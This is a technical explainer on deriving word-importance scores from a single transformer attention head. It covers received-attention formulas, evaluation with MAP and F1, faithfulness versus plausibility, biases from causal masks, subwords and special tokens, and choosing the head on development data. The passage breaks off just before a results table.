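# Scoring tokens by the attention of a single transformer head: how the head is chosen and why the choice is fragile

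## Attention heads, token labels and the measures used to compare them

A transformer is a neural network in which each word of a text can draw information directly from the other words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most language models since then have used some version of it. Its attention heads control how much each word draws from each of the others. For every text, a head produces a table of weights, and researchers have often tried to use these tables to identify which words matter. One of the simplest ways is to pick one head and use the average weight each word receives in it as the word's importance. But a model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and their tables differ a great deal, so the scores depend heavily on which head is chosen.

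### Tokens, queries, keys and values

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so a common word is usually one token, while a rare one may become three or four. Models of this family also place a special token, [CLS], which stands for no word, in front of the text. Many classifiers use its final vector to represent the whole text.

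The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head computes attention weights from the queries and keys, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the values.

To update the token "rain" in the sentence "It may rain", a head computes the dot product of the query of "rain" with the key of each token (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results), then divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. If this gives 0 for "It", 2 for "may" and 1 for "rain", the softmax function turns these numbers into weights by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their total. The powers are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head's output for "rain" is 0.09 times the value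 of "It", plus 0.67 times the value of "may", plus 0.24 times the value of "rain".

(The division by √d is there for the sake of training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors give large dot products, and that a softmax over large numbers has gradients too small to learn from.)

A head does this for all tokens at once. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) uses the letter A for the softmax part, and this A is the attention matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i places on token j. With invented numbers for the first two rows, the matrix for the example looks like this:

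| | on "It" | on "may" | on "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| from "It" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| from "may" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| from "rain" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The softmax works row by row, so each row sums to 1. Column sums can differ from 1, as they do for "may" (1.67) and "rain" (0.64). The single-head method uses the mean of a column, called the received-attention score, as the token's importance. The row constraint is awkward when no word in a sentence deserves special weight, because each token must still distribute a total attention of 1.

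In models that write text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Each token's attention weights therefore sum to 1 over itself and the tokens before it, and all entries above the diagonal of the attention matrix are zero.

### Layers, heads and the number of candidates

Each head produces one attention matrix per text. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, then joins their outputs and passes the result through a small network. The resulting vectors are the input to the next layer. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer because they reasoned that a single head would average together kinds of information better kept separate. When they inspected the trained heads, they found that different heads clearly performed different tasks. Researchers identify a head by its layer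 and its number within that layer.

Attention weights are harder to interpret in later layers because each layer works on the output of the one before. In the first layer, the weight on "rain" applies to the vector of that word. By the tenth layer, the vector at that position already contains information from the whole sentence, so a heavy weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself matters much.

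The number of candidate heads is the number of layers times the number of heads in each layer. *RobBERT* (2020) describes a Dutch model with the same architecture as RoBERTa-base and gives 12 layers of 12 heads. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 layers of 32 heads. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) counts 1,600 heads in LLaMA2-13B. This fits the 40 layers of 40 heads that *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists for the first LLaMA-13B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much larger model with 126 layers of 128 heads.

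| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Candidate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 |

Mistral-7B saves memory by sharing eight sets of keys and values among the 32 heads in each layer. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention matrix, so the total is still 1,024 heads.

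### From a label on the sentence to labels on its words

The single-head method meets a practical need. Suppose a program flags sentences that contain a grammatical error but outputs only one number for each sentence. A student whose sentence is flagged will want to know which word is wrong.

A sentence classifier is trained on labels for whole sentences, with none for individual words. Token-level labels mark the words that carry the property being classified. For example, in a sentence from CoNLL 2010, a dataset for detecting uncertain language, biologists write that the idea of a single kind of Th17 cell "may not be correct, as there seems to be further complexity". The sentence is labeled "uncertain", and the token-level labels mark "may" and "seems".

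Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, noted that training on token-level labels requires people to mark every word by hand, and to do it again for each task, subject area and language. They proposed to train on sentence labels alone and infer the word labels from the attention weights, using an older kind of network with a single attention module built for the purpose. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, applied the idea to RoBERTa-base, which has 144 attention heads, none of them designed for the task.

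The procedure still needs some token-level labels. Researchers usually split a dataset into training data, which the model learns from, development data, which they use for decisions such as when to stop training, and test data, which give the final result. Bujel and colleagues also used the development data to pick the head, which requires labels on individual words. This takes much less labelling than a full training set would, since a development set is much smaller (for CoNLL 2010 they set aside a tenth of the training sentences).

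The human marks are also less reliable than the term "gold standard" suggests. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.84 for words that carry sentiment, 0.64 for words that make a sentence ungrammatical and 0.46 for words that make a post hateful. The first two figures are probably too high, because the annotators were checking marks that a language model had proposed. No score can match the human marks much better than people match each other, which is a low limit for hate speech.

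Attention is attractive for this task because the model already computes it when classifying the sentence, so scoring the tokens requires no further runs. LIME, a common alternative, hides random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each altered sentence and fits a simple model to the results. Bujel and colleagues had it generate 5,000 altered versions of every sentence.

Scores of this kind have other uses. In *Adaptive Sparse ViT*, Liu, Wu and Guo (2022) speed up image classifiers by dropping image patches that receive little attention. Lin and colleagues estimate a model's confidence by weighting the words of its answer by attention, so that words that matter for the question count for more. In systems that answer from retrieved documents, importance scores could show which passage an answer came from, but Sun (2026) found in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied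 Explanations* that highlighted tokens are not necessarily a good guide to this.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An importance score can be judged on two separate properties, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers usually estimate the plausibility of word scores by how well they agree with the words that people mark, and their faithfulness by removing the high-scoring words and checking whether the model's output changes.

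Suppose a classifier correctly labels "These results may reflect contamination" as uncertain, with a probability of 0.94. Nearly every training sentence containing "results" happened to be uncertain, so the classifier has come to depend on that word. Deleting "may" lowers the probability only to 0.92, while deleting "results" lowers it to 0.35. A score that puts all its weight on "may" is plausible, since any reader would mark the same word, but it is unfaithful because the classifier barely uses that word. Putting all the weight on "results" would be faithful, though it would look absurd to a reader. This could happen with a real classifier, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that the patterns a text classifier picks up need not match a human understanding of the task.

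The drop in probability is a standard measure, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call comprehensiveness in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with human marks. It is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus its probability after the chosen words are removed. In the example it is 0.02 for "may" and 0.59 for "results". A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the chosen words and checks how much the prediction changes. Both measures are imperfect because, as Sun points out, a sentence with words removed is unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of any change may come from the input being unusual.

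Plausibility and faithfulness do not imply each other, and usefulness implies neither. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model and would make better decisions with them than without, yet the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that tests of faithfulness must not use human labels, because such labels record what the model ought to rely on.

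Choosing the head that best matches token-level labels selects for plausibility. That is enough for the teacher with the flagged sentence, because the student needs to know which word is wrong, not how the classifier found it. Someone auditing the classifier also needs the scores to reflect how it reached its decision, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights are faithful in this sense.

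### Precision, recall, F1 and average precision

Measuring agreement with human marks takes some care, because a head gives numbers and the marks are yes or no. Consider a sentence of six words, "It seems cells may divide early", in which the annotators have marked "seems" and "may". Suppose a head gives these scores:

| It | seems | cells | may | divide | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

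To get yes-or-no answers one sets a threshold and labels every word above it positive. Precision is the share of the words labelled positive that really are positive. Recall is the share of the truly positive words that the labelling catches. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. All three move with the threshold:

| Threshold | Words above it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
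|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | seems | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.18 | seems, cells | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | seems, cells, may | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The scores are the same in all three rows, but F1 ranges from 0.50 to 0.80. A low F1 can therefore come from a poor head or a badly placed threshold.

Average precision avoids the problem by using only the order of the words. From the highest score to the lowest, they are "seems", "cells", "may", "divide", "early" and "It". At each truly positive word, precision is the share of words up to and including that one that are positive. It is 1/1 at "seems", in first place, and 2/3 at "may", in third. The average precision is the mean of the two, (1 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking, with both positive words at the top, would score 1, and the worst, with both at the bottom, would score (1/5 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.27.

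Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this figure over many sentences, and papers usually multiply it by 100. Rei and Søgaard kept F1 as their main measure for detecting errors and uncertainty, but also reported MAP because it is fairer to a method that only needs a different threshold. DeYoung and colleagues use a similar measure, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies this measure to attention weights and treats a word as more positive the more annotators marked it.

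Even random rankings score above zero on MAP. Shuffling the six words at random gives an average of 0.53, and the worst possible ranking still scores 0.27. The chance level is lower for longer sentences with fewer marked words, but it doesn't reach zero. Bujel and colleagues evaluated random scores and got a MAP of 33.95 out of 100 on FCE, a dataset of essays by learners of English with the errors marked, and 14.15 on CoNLL 2010. A MAP of 40 would therefore be a small gain over guessing on FCE and a large one on CoNLL 2010.

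The same random scores had an F1 of 23.19 on FCE but only 1.63 on CoNLL 2010. The second is so low because F1 pools the words of all sentences, and most sentences in CoNLL 2010 contain no expression of uncertainty, so every word labelled positive in those sentences is a mistake. MAP leaves these sentences out, because average precision is undefined without a positive word. The random scores' MAP of 14.15 is about what random ranking yields for one marked word in a sentence of 27. A head can therefore rank words very well within the sentences that contain a hedge, wrongly label words positive in all the others, and have a high MAP but a very low F1.

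## Turning one head's attention into a score for each word

The received-attention score of a token is the mean of its column in a head's attention matrix A. For token j in a text of n tokens, the formula is

s_j = (1/n) Σ_i A_ij

where the sum runs over all tokens i, including j itself. Take the tokens [CLS], "it", "may" and "rain", and suppose a head has these (invented) weights:

| | on [CLS] | on "it" | on "may" | on "rain" |
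|---|---|---|---|---|
| from [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| from "it" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| from "may" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| from "rain" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| column sum | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| score s_j | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

"May" has the highest score, 0.45, mostly because [CLS] and "rain" each place 0.60 of their attention on it. [CLS] comes second, but it doesn't stand for a word, so we have to remove it before comparing the scores with human marks. The three remaining scores add up to 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 restores the total to 1 and gives 0.14 for "it", 0.64 for "may" and 0.21 for "rain".

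This division doesn't change the ranking of words within a sentence, so MAP stays the same. F1 can change because the divisor differs from sentence to sentence. One can also leave out the [CLS] row, which the averages above include. Averaging the other three rows and rescaling gives 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21, so the scores hardly change in this example.

The idea predates its use for labelling words. *SpAtten* (2020), a design for speeding up attention, adds up the attention weight each token receives from all tokens and all heads of a layer, and discards the tokens with the lowest totals.

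### What follows from a fixed total

Every row of A sums to 1, so the n rows together sum to n, and the scores sum to

Σ_j s_j = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij = (1/n) · n = 1.

The average score is therefore 1/n, which is 0.10 in a sentence of ten tokens and 0.025 in a sentence of forty. A threshold of 0.08 would label an average word in the short sentence positive, but a word in the long sentence would need more than three times the average score to be labeled positive. A threshold tuned on development data is a compromise between sentence lengths.

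The column sum, n · s_j, averages 1 at any sentence length, but whether it makes scores comparable across lengths depends on the head. It suits a head that spreads its weight widely and gives the relevant words, say, three times as much as the rest. If a head instead places nearly all its weight on words of uncertainty, "may" will get a plain score of about 0.8 in short and long sentences alike, so the plain scores are already comparable. The column sum for "may" would rise from 8 in a 10-word sentence to 32 in a 40-word one, even though its share of the attention is the same.

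Because the total is fixed, a higher score for one positive word also leaves less for the others. Fewer than 1/t tokens can score above a threshold t, so at most one token can score above 0.5 and at most four above 0.2, however many mistakes a learner made in the sentence. Bujel and colleagues print the scores for part of the sentence about Th17 cells, where the annotators marked "may" and "seems". In that excerpt, "seems" scored 0.37, "may" scored 0.17, and no other word scored above 0.03. Both marked words rank above all the others, but a threshold of 0.2 would miss "may".

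A sentence with no positive word has the opposite problem, because the weight must still go somewhere. The highest score in a text is never below 1/n. In a plain statement of six tokens, some token must score at least 0.17, as much as "may" did in the Th17 sentence. This is one way in which a head can combine a high MAP with a low F1. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, used attention to locate errors in machine translations and saw their scores do worse on the better translations, probably because those contain few errors. (Average precision also has a lower chance level when there is less to find, so some of the drop may come from the measure.)

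Rei and Søgaard avoided the fixed total in their purpose-built attention module. They passed each token's raw score e through the logistic function, σ(e) = 1/(1 + exp(−e)), which gives a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other tokens' scores. Two words can then both score 0.99, a plain sentence can have no high scores, and 0.5 is a natural threshold. The network divides these numbers by their total only when computing a weighted sum.

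The risk of that freedom is that every word can get the same high score. When Bujel and colleagues put such a module on top of RoBERTa, it gave 0.99 to all fourteen words in the Th17 excerpt. A version with sharper weights gave 0.99 to "may" and "seems", 0.94 to "not", and low scores to the rest.

An ordinary head applies a softmax to its scores, but the scores can also be read before that step. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, tried this because it allows negative scores. They used BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and ranked ten ways of scoring words by how well they agreed with human marks. Without the softmax, the average rank of a setup that they fixed once per dataset worsened from 2.4 to 5.8 for BERT, but only from 3.0 to 3.2 for DistilBERT.

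### Other readings of the same matrix

The column mean is one of four readings that Mylonas and colleagues compare. The others are the row of [CLS], the column of [CLS] and the maximum of each column. For the example they give:

| Reading | [CLS] | "it" | "may" | "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column mean | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Row of [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Column of [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
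| Column maximum | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The [CLS] row shows how much [CLS] attends to each token. Using it as the score makes most sense in the last layer of a classifier that bases its decision only on the final [CLS] vector, because no other row in that layer can affect the output. A column mean there mostly averages rows that have no effect. In earlier layers, every row matters because each token's vector feeds into the next layer. The column mean then includes attention from other tokens, which can pass information to [CLS] in later layers and which the [CLS] row leaves out.

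The row can also be rather flat. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured how widely [CLS] spreads its attention in BERT's last layer, on texts of up to 128 tokens. They found an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They measured BERT before any training as a sentence classifier, and such training may well sharpen the attention.

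Direct comparisons of the two readings are largely inconclusive. *Learned Thresholds Token Merging and Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2023) tested both for discarding image patches and found the column mean better by an insignificant margin. *DCP-Prune* (2026) uses the [CLS] row, averaged over heads, as one part of its score for image patches.

For text, Mylonas and colleagues searched for the best combination of head, layer and reading for each input separately. The best combination used the row of [CLS] in 43% of cases, the column of [CLS] in 24%, and the column mean or maximum in the remaining third. But in BERT the search tried each reading with 196 combinations of head and layer settings, so a reading can do well in this search without being the best one for a head fixed in advance.

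The [CLS] column instead shows how much each token draws from [CLS]. Each entry comes from a different row, so the column has no fixed total, and two positive words can both have high values. However, a high value does not mean that the token supplies anything. Clark and colleagues describe a BERT head in which the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], a special token that marks the end of a text. In a head like that, the words that put heavy weight on a special token tend to be those outside the head's specialty. Using the [CLS] column as a score is reasonable only if labelled examples show that the relevant words draw more on [CLS] in the head being used.

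The column maximum suits words that matter a great deal to only one other word. Suppose that in a sentence of twenty tokens, "not" gets 0.90 from its verb and 0.01 from each of the other nineteen. Its mean is 0.055, barely above the average of 0.05, while its maximum is 0.90. But the maximum depends on a single row, which may be the token's own, so any token that places 0.90 of its attention on itself scores at least 0.90.

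Some evidence for using the maximum comes from work on reducing the memory a model needs. A model that writes text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and this store becomes very large for long texts. *KVCompose* (Akulov, Sana and colleagues, 2025) shrinks it by keeping only the tokens with high attention scores. In tests on Llama-3.1 8B, taking the maximum of the weights that a token received consistently preserved more of the model's accuracy than taking the average. These tests measure which tokens the model needs, so they bear on faithfulness more than on agreement with human marks.

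One can also average only some of the rows. In Treviso and colleagues' task, the input is a sentence followed by its translation, and some heads linked words in one to their counterparts in the other. For these heads, they scored each word by averaging only the rows that belong to the other sentence.

*TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) also scores each token from its own row of the attention matrix. The score is 1 − H_i / log n, where H_i = −Σ_j A_ij log A_ij is the row's entropy. It is 1 if the token puts all its attention on one token and 0 if it spreads it evenly. In the example, "rain" gets 0.21, "it" 0.14 and "may" 0.12, so "may" comes last even though it receives the most attention. *TRIM* averages this score with the received attention, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, to pick training examples for language models. The small example is a reason for caution in using this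 to label words, because how sharply a token attends can be unrelated to how much attention it receives.

### The advantage of early tokens in left-to-right models

So far, every token could attend to every other. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask stops each token from attending to later ones, which badly distorts the column means.

Suppose that a head spreads each token's attention weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to. With four tokens, the rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Averaging each column gives scores of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The first token scores almost twice as high as the second only because of its position.

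In general the score of token j under even attention is

s_j = (1/n)(1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n).

In a text of 100 tokens, the first token gets a score of 0.052 and the last gets 0.0001, a ratio of more than 500. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) derives the same kind of sum for a variant in which tokens after the first cannot attend to themselves.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZipCache*, point out two causes of early tokens' advantage. Early tokens receive weight from more rows, ranging from n rows for the first token to one for the last. The early rows also divide their total of 1 among fewer tokens, so the weights in them are larger. The same bias affects images, because models read the patches in a fixed order. *VidLaDA* (2026) notes that the first patch, for example the top left corner, gets extra weight just because of its position.

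The correction that He and colleagues propose is to divide each column sum by the number of tokens able to attend to that token, which is n − j + 1, instead of by n. Nagaraj and colleagues do the same. (If one takes literally Bujel and colleagues' description of their score, an average over the tokens that attend to the word, it already amounts to this. In RoBERTa all tokens do, so there is no difference.)

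He and colleagues show the effect on a prompt that ended with a maths question. The question's tokens ranked as unimportant under the plain sums but among the most important under the corrected scores. But the correction removes only the first cause. When attention is spread evenly, the four tokens still get scores of 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25.

To remove both causes, one can multiply row i by i before averaging:

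s′_j = (1/(n − j + 1)) Σ_{i≥j} i · A_ij.

Each weight is then relative to an even share of its row, and every token scores exactly 1 when attention is even.

| Score under even attention | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column mean | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Divided by the number able to attend | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Rows multiplied by i as well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
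| Last token's row only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Late tokens still have less data after either correction. The last token's score depends on one number, its attention weight on itself, so it is much noisier than the score of a token near the start.

Using only the last token's row avoids the counting problem. In a left-to-right model, only the last token can attend to the whole text, so it has much the same role as [CLS]. The column maximum is useless for the first token in such a model, because that token can attend only to itself and always gets a maximum of 1.

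A single row has drawbacks too, because it reflects what matters for the model's next step. Akulov and colleagues make this point about TOVA, a method that drops whichever token currently gets the least attention. A compromise is to sum over the last w rows. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) uses this sum as one of its two basic scores.

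None of these corrections affects preferences that the model has learned. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) examines the last token's attention row in models that match captions to images, and finds much less attention on the later parts of the caption. The models may have learned to prefer early positions, or they may attend there for the good reason that long captions tend to open with a summary.

In many heads the first token's lead is also far larger than arithmetic requires, because the token serves as an attention sink, which receives attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures sinks with the same column mean that other work uses to score importance. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) sets the first token's score to zero before examining the rest.

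The scores are also harder to compute for long texts. The attention matrix has n² entries, and fast implementations of attention process it in blocks without storing it. Averaging each column therefore requires a slower method that stores the whole matrix. He et al. avoid this by computing the weights for a small sample of rows and estimating the scores from those.

### From pieces of words to words

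Annotators mark words, but the scores belong to tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits needs a rule for merging the scores of its pieces. Suppose "complexity" becomes "complex" with 0.08 and "ity" with 0.06, and "may" is a single token with 0.10. "Complexity" ranks below "may" if we take the maximum of its pieces, 0.08, but above it if we take their sum, 0.14.

Bujel and colleagues take the maximum, which worked well on their development data. Treviso and colleagues tried the sum, the mean and the maximum and found the sum best overall. The two groups worked on different tasks and models, so their choices don't contradict each other.

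Summing the attention on a word's pieces keeps the total across words at 1, but it favours words with many pieces. If attention is spread evenly over the pieces, a three-piece word scores three times as high as a one-piece word. This bias may help with some tasks, such as finding errors, because a misspelled word is usually missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary and so is split into several pieces, which raises its score. It hurts when the task is to find words that express uncertainty, because these are mostly short and common and so tend to have few pieces.

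The maximum has a weaker bias of the same kind, since the highest of several noisy numbers tends to exceed a single one. The mean has no such bias when attention is even, but it lowers the score of a word in which only one piece gets much weight.

It is also possible to merge inside the matrix, before computing any score. Clark and colleagues, for whom about 8% of words were split, sum the attention going to the pieces of a word and average the attention coming from them. For words a and b the new weight is

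B_ab = (1/|a|) Σ_{i∈a} Σ_{j∈b} A_ij

where |a| is the number of pieces in a. Each row of B still sums to 1. Column means of B differ slightly from summed token scores, because a word in three pieces now counts as one row instead of three.

### Special tokens and padding

In BERT and related models, much of the attention goes to tokens that don't represent words. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, [SEP]. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would have given [SEP] about 1/64 of the attention.

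It seems better to drop the special tokens without rescaling the other scores, at least in heads that put most of their attention on special tokens when no word is relevant. Rescaling, as with [CLS] in the example, doesn't change the ranking of words within a sentence, but it can make a threshold less accurate. This is because the words of a sentence can all have low scores only when the special tokens get most of the weight, and rescaling removes that information. Suppose that in a sentence without any expression of uncertainty, the special tokens get 0.94 and the top word gets 0.03. In a second sentence, the special tokens get 0.30 and "may" gets 0.45. Before rescaling, a threshold of 0.4 separates the two sentences correctly. After rescaling, the top words have scores of 0.50 and 0.64, so the same threshold labels both sentences positive.

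Programs process texts in batches and fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens until all have the same length. A mask gives the padding tokens zero weight, as it does for later tokens in left-to-right models. In most implementations, however, the padding tokens still have rows, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the real tokens. If a text of four tokens gets six padding tokens, six of the ten rows in an average over all rows would belong to padding tokens. The average should include only the real tokens' rows and divide by the number of real tokens.

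### Scaling by the value vectors and their gradients

A head's output for token i is the sum of A_ij v_j over all tokens j, where v_j is the value vector of token j. What token j contributes is therefore the vector A_ij v_j, and its length is A_ij ‖v_j‖. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. Averaging the lengths over all rows gives a scaled score:

(1/n) Σ_i A_ij ‖v_j‖ = s_j ‖v_j‖.

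The norm ‖v_j‖ doesn't depend on i, so it factors out of the sum, and each token's scaled score is its received attention times its norm. If the norms in the example are 0.5 for [CLS], 1 for "it", 2 for "may" and 3 for "rain", the scaled scores are 0.15, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.45. [CLS] drops from second place to third. The scores no longer sum to 1, so every token in a sentence can now score low if the attention goes to tokens with short value vectors.

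*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this kind of analysis. Its version includes the matrix W^O, which converts a head's output back to the dimension of the token vectors. For an input vector x, the paper defines f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O, where W^V and b^V produce the value vector, and measures ‖A_ij f(x_j)‖. This is more complete because W^O may stretch some value vectors and shrink others. Treviso and colleagues leave out W^O and use the plain norm of the value vector.

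Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, ‖f(x)‖ typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average within a head, so scaling attention weights by it changes the scores of most words only mildly. Scaling matters more for special tokens, where a high weight tends to come with a small norm. The rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.34 for [CLS], compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Scaling therefore removes much of the weight on special tokens without requiring a list of them.

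It also lowers the scores of common words. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the attention weights showed no such relation. Lower scores for common words could be a drawback for the tasks here, since "may" is a common word and learners often get articles and prepositions wrong.

In larger models the norms vary more. Akulov and colleagues report differences of nearly a hundredfold, but scaling by the norms brought only modest gains for Qwen models and clearly hurt Llama-3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues had better results with LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. They multiplied the attention each token received by the sum of the absolute values in its value vector (the L1 norm). When they kept half of the stored tokens, the scaled scores beat the plain ones on 12 to 14 of 16 tasks, depending on the model and the basic score. They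 had to exempt the first few tokens of the text. The scaled score would have discarded these tokens because their value vectors are close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum, but removing them shifts the weights of all the other tokens and makes the model worse.

Length also says nothing about direction. Two long contributions that point opposite ways cancel out, and later layers may ignore a long vector entirely. A gradient addresses the second problem. If y is the model's output, such as the probability of "uncertain", then ∂y/∂v_j measures how strongly y responds to a small change in the value vector of token j. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, multiply the attention weights by the norm of this gradient, which turns the received-attention score into

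s_j ‖∂y/∂v_j‖.

Attention enters this formula twice. Token j's value vector affects the output only through the head's outputs o_i, so its gradient is ∂y/∂v_j = Σ_i A_ij ∂y/∂o_i, which contains column j of the attention matrix. The product therefore tends to favour heavily attended tokens even more than the plain score does. But each weight A_ij contributes to the gradient only to the extent that o_i affects the output. In the last layer of a [CLS] classifier, ∂y/∂o_i is zero for every row except [CLS], so the gradient is the attention weight from [CLS] to token j times a factor common to all tokens.

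The gradient-based score requires a backward pass through the network for every text, which the other scores in this family don't need. Scaling by the value norm, for example, uses only numbers the model has already computed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) brings in the model's output in another way, by multiplying the value-scaled attention by the head's causal effect. This effect is the change in an answer's probability when the head's output from one run replaces its output in another. It is the same for every token within a single text and head, so it cannot change which word scores highest. It matters only when one adds scores across texts or compares heads.

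## Choosing the head on development data, and how the chosen head performed

A single pass of a sentence through RoBERTa-base produces 144 attention matrices, and each one gives its own score for every word. Bujel and colleagues choose among the 144 heads by checking their scores against token-level labels on development data:

1. Train the classifier on sentence labels.
2. Run it on the development sentences and compute the received-attention score of every word in every head.
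3. Compute each head's MAP against the token-level labels.
4. Keep the head with the highest MAP.
5. Try a range of thresholds on that head's scores and keep the one with the highest token-level F1.
6. Fix the head and the threshold, then score the test sentences once.

Comparing all 144 heads takes little computation, because one pass per sentence serves them all. The last step tests only the chosen head on the test data, so that the selection doesn't inflate the reported result. If one tried all heads on the test data and reported the best, part of its lead would come from chance, as part of its lead on the development data already does.

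### Three ways to define the best head

Step 3 can use criteria other than agreement with human marks, and a different criterion can select a different head. For example, the classifier described earlier labels "These results may reflect contamination" as uncertain mainly because of the word "results". Suppose head A scores "may" highest and head B scores "results" highest. Head A agrees better with the token-level labels, but head B does better on a deletion test, because removing "results" lowers the classifier's probability far more than removing "may".

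A deletion test needs no human-marked words, but it does need extra runs of the classifier. If the test deletes only each head's top word, a sentence of 20 words takes at most 20 extra runs, however many heads there are. If it deletes the top five words, almost every head may need its own run. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras use the change in a model's output after deletion to choose a scoring method for each text, partly because earlier research had found no method that was clearly best across text classification tasks. If the same is true of heads, a head chosen for one task has to be checked again on the next.

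One can also judge a head by how well a larger system works with its scores. Lin and colleagues' confidence estimates, for example, weight the words of an answer by attention, so a head can be tested by whether the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone must mark the answers as right or wrong, which is much quicker than marking words. But a head can do well on this test for reasons that have little to do with importance. If the probability of an answer's last word happens to be a good sign of correctness, a head that puts all its weight on that word will do well, even though its scores would be useless to a reader who wants to know which words matter.

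Bujel and colleagues wanted to label the same words that people label, so token-level labels were the right criterion for them.

### Results on three datasets

Bujel and colleagues tested the method on FCE, CoNLL 2010 and BEA 2019. BEA 2019 contains essays that learners of English submitted to an online writing platform, with the errors marked. The positive words are errors in FCE and BEA 2019, and words that express uncertainty in CoNLL 2010. They make up about 15% of the words in FCE, 10% in BEA 2019 and fewer than 1% in CoNLL 2010.

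They trained RoBERTa-base on sentences of up to 128 tokens, with five random seeds. It classified sentences well, with an F1 of 84.51 on FCE, 83.66 on BEA 2019 and 86.66 on CoNLL 2010. The table gives the results for individual words on the test data. "Soft attention" is Rei and Søgaard's attention module on top of RoBERTa, and "weighted soft attention" is the version with sharper weights. The last row is Rei and Søgaard's original network, which has no transformer.

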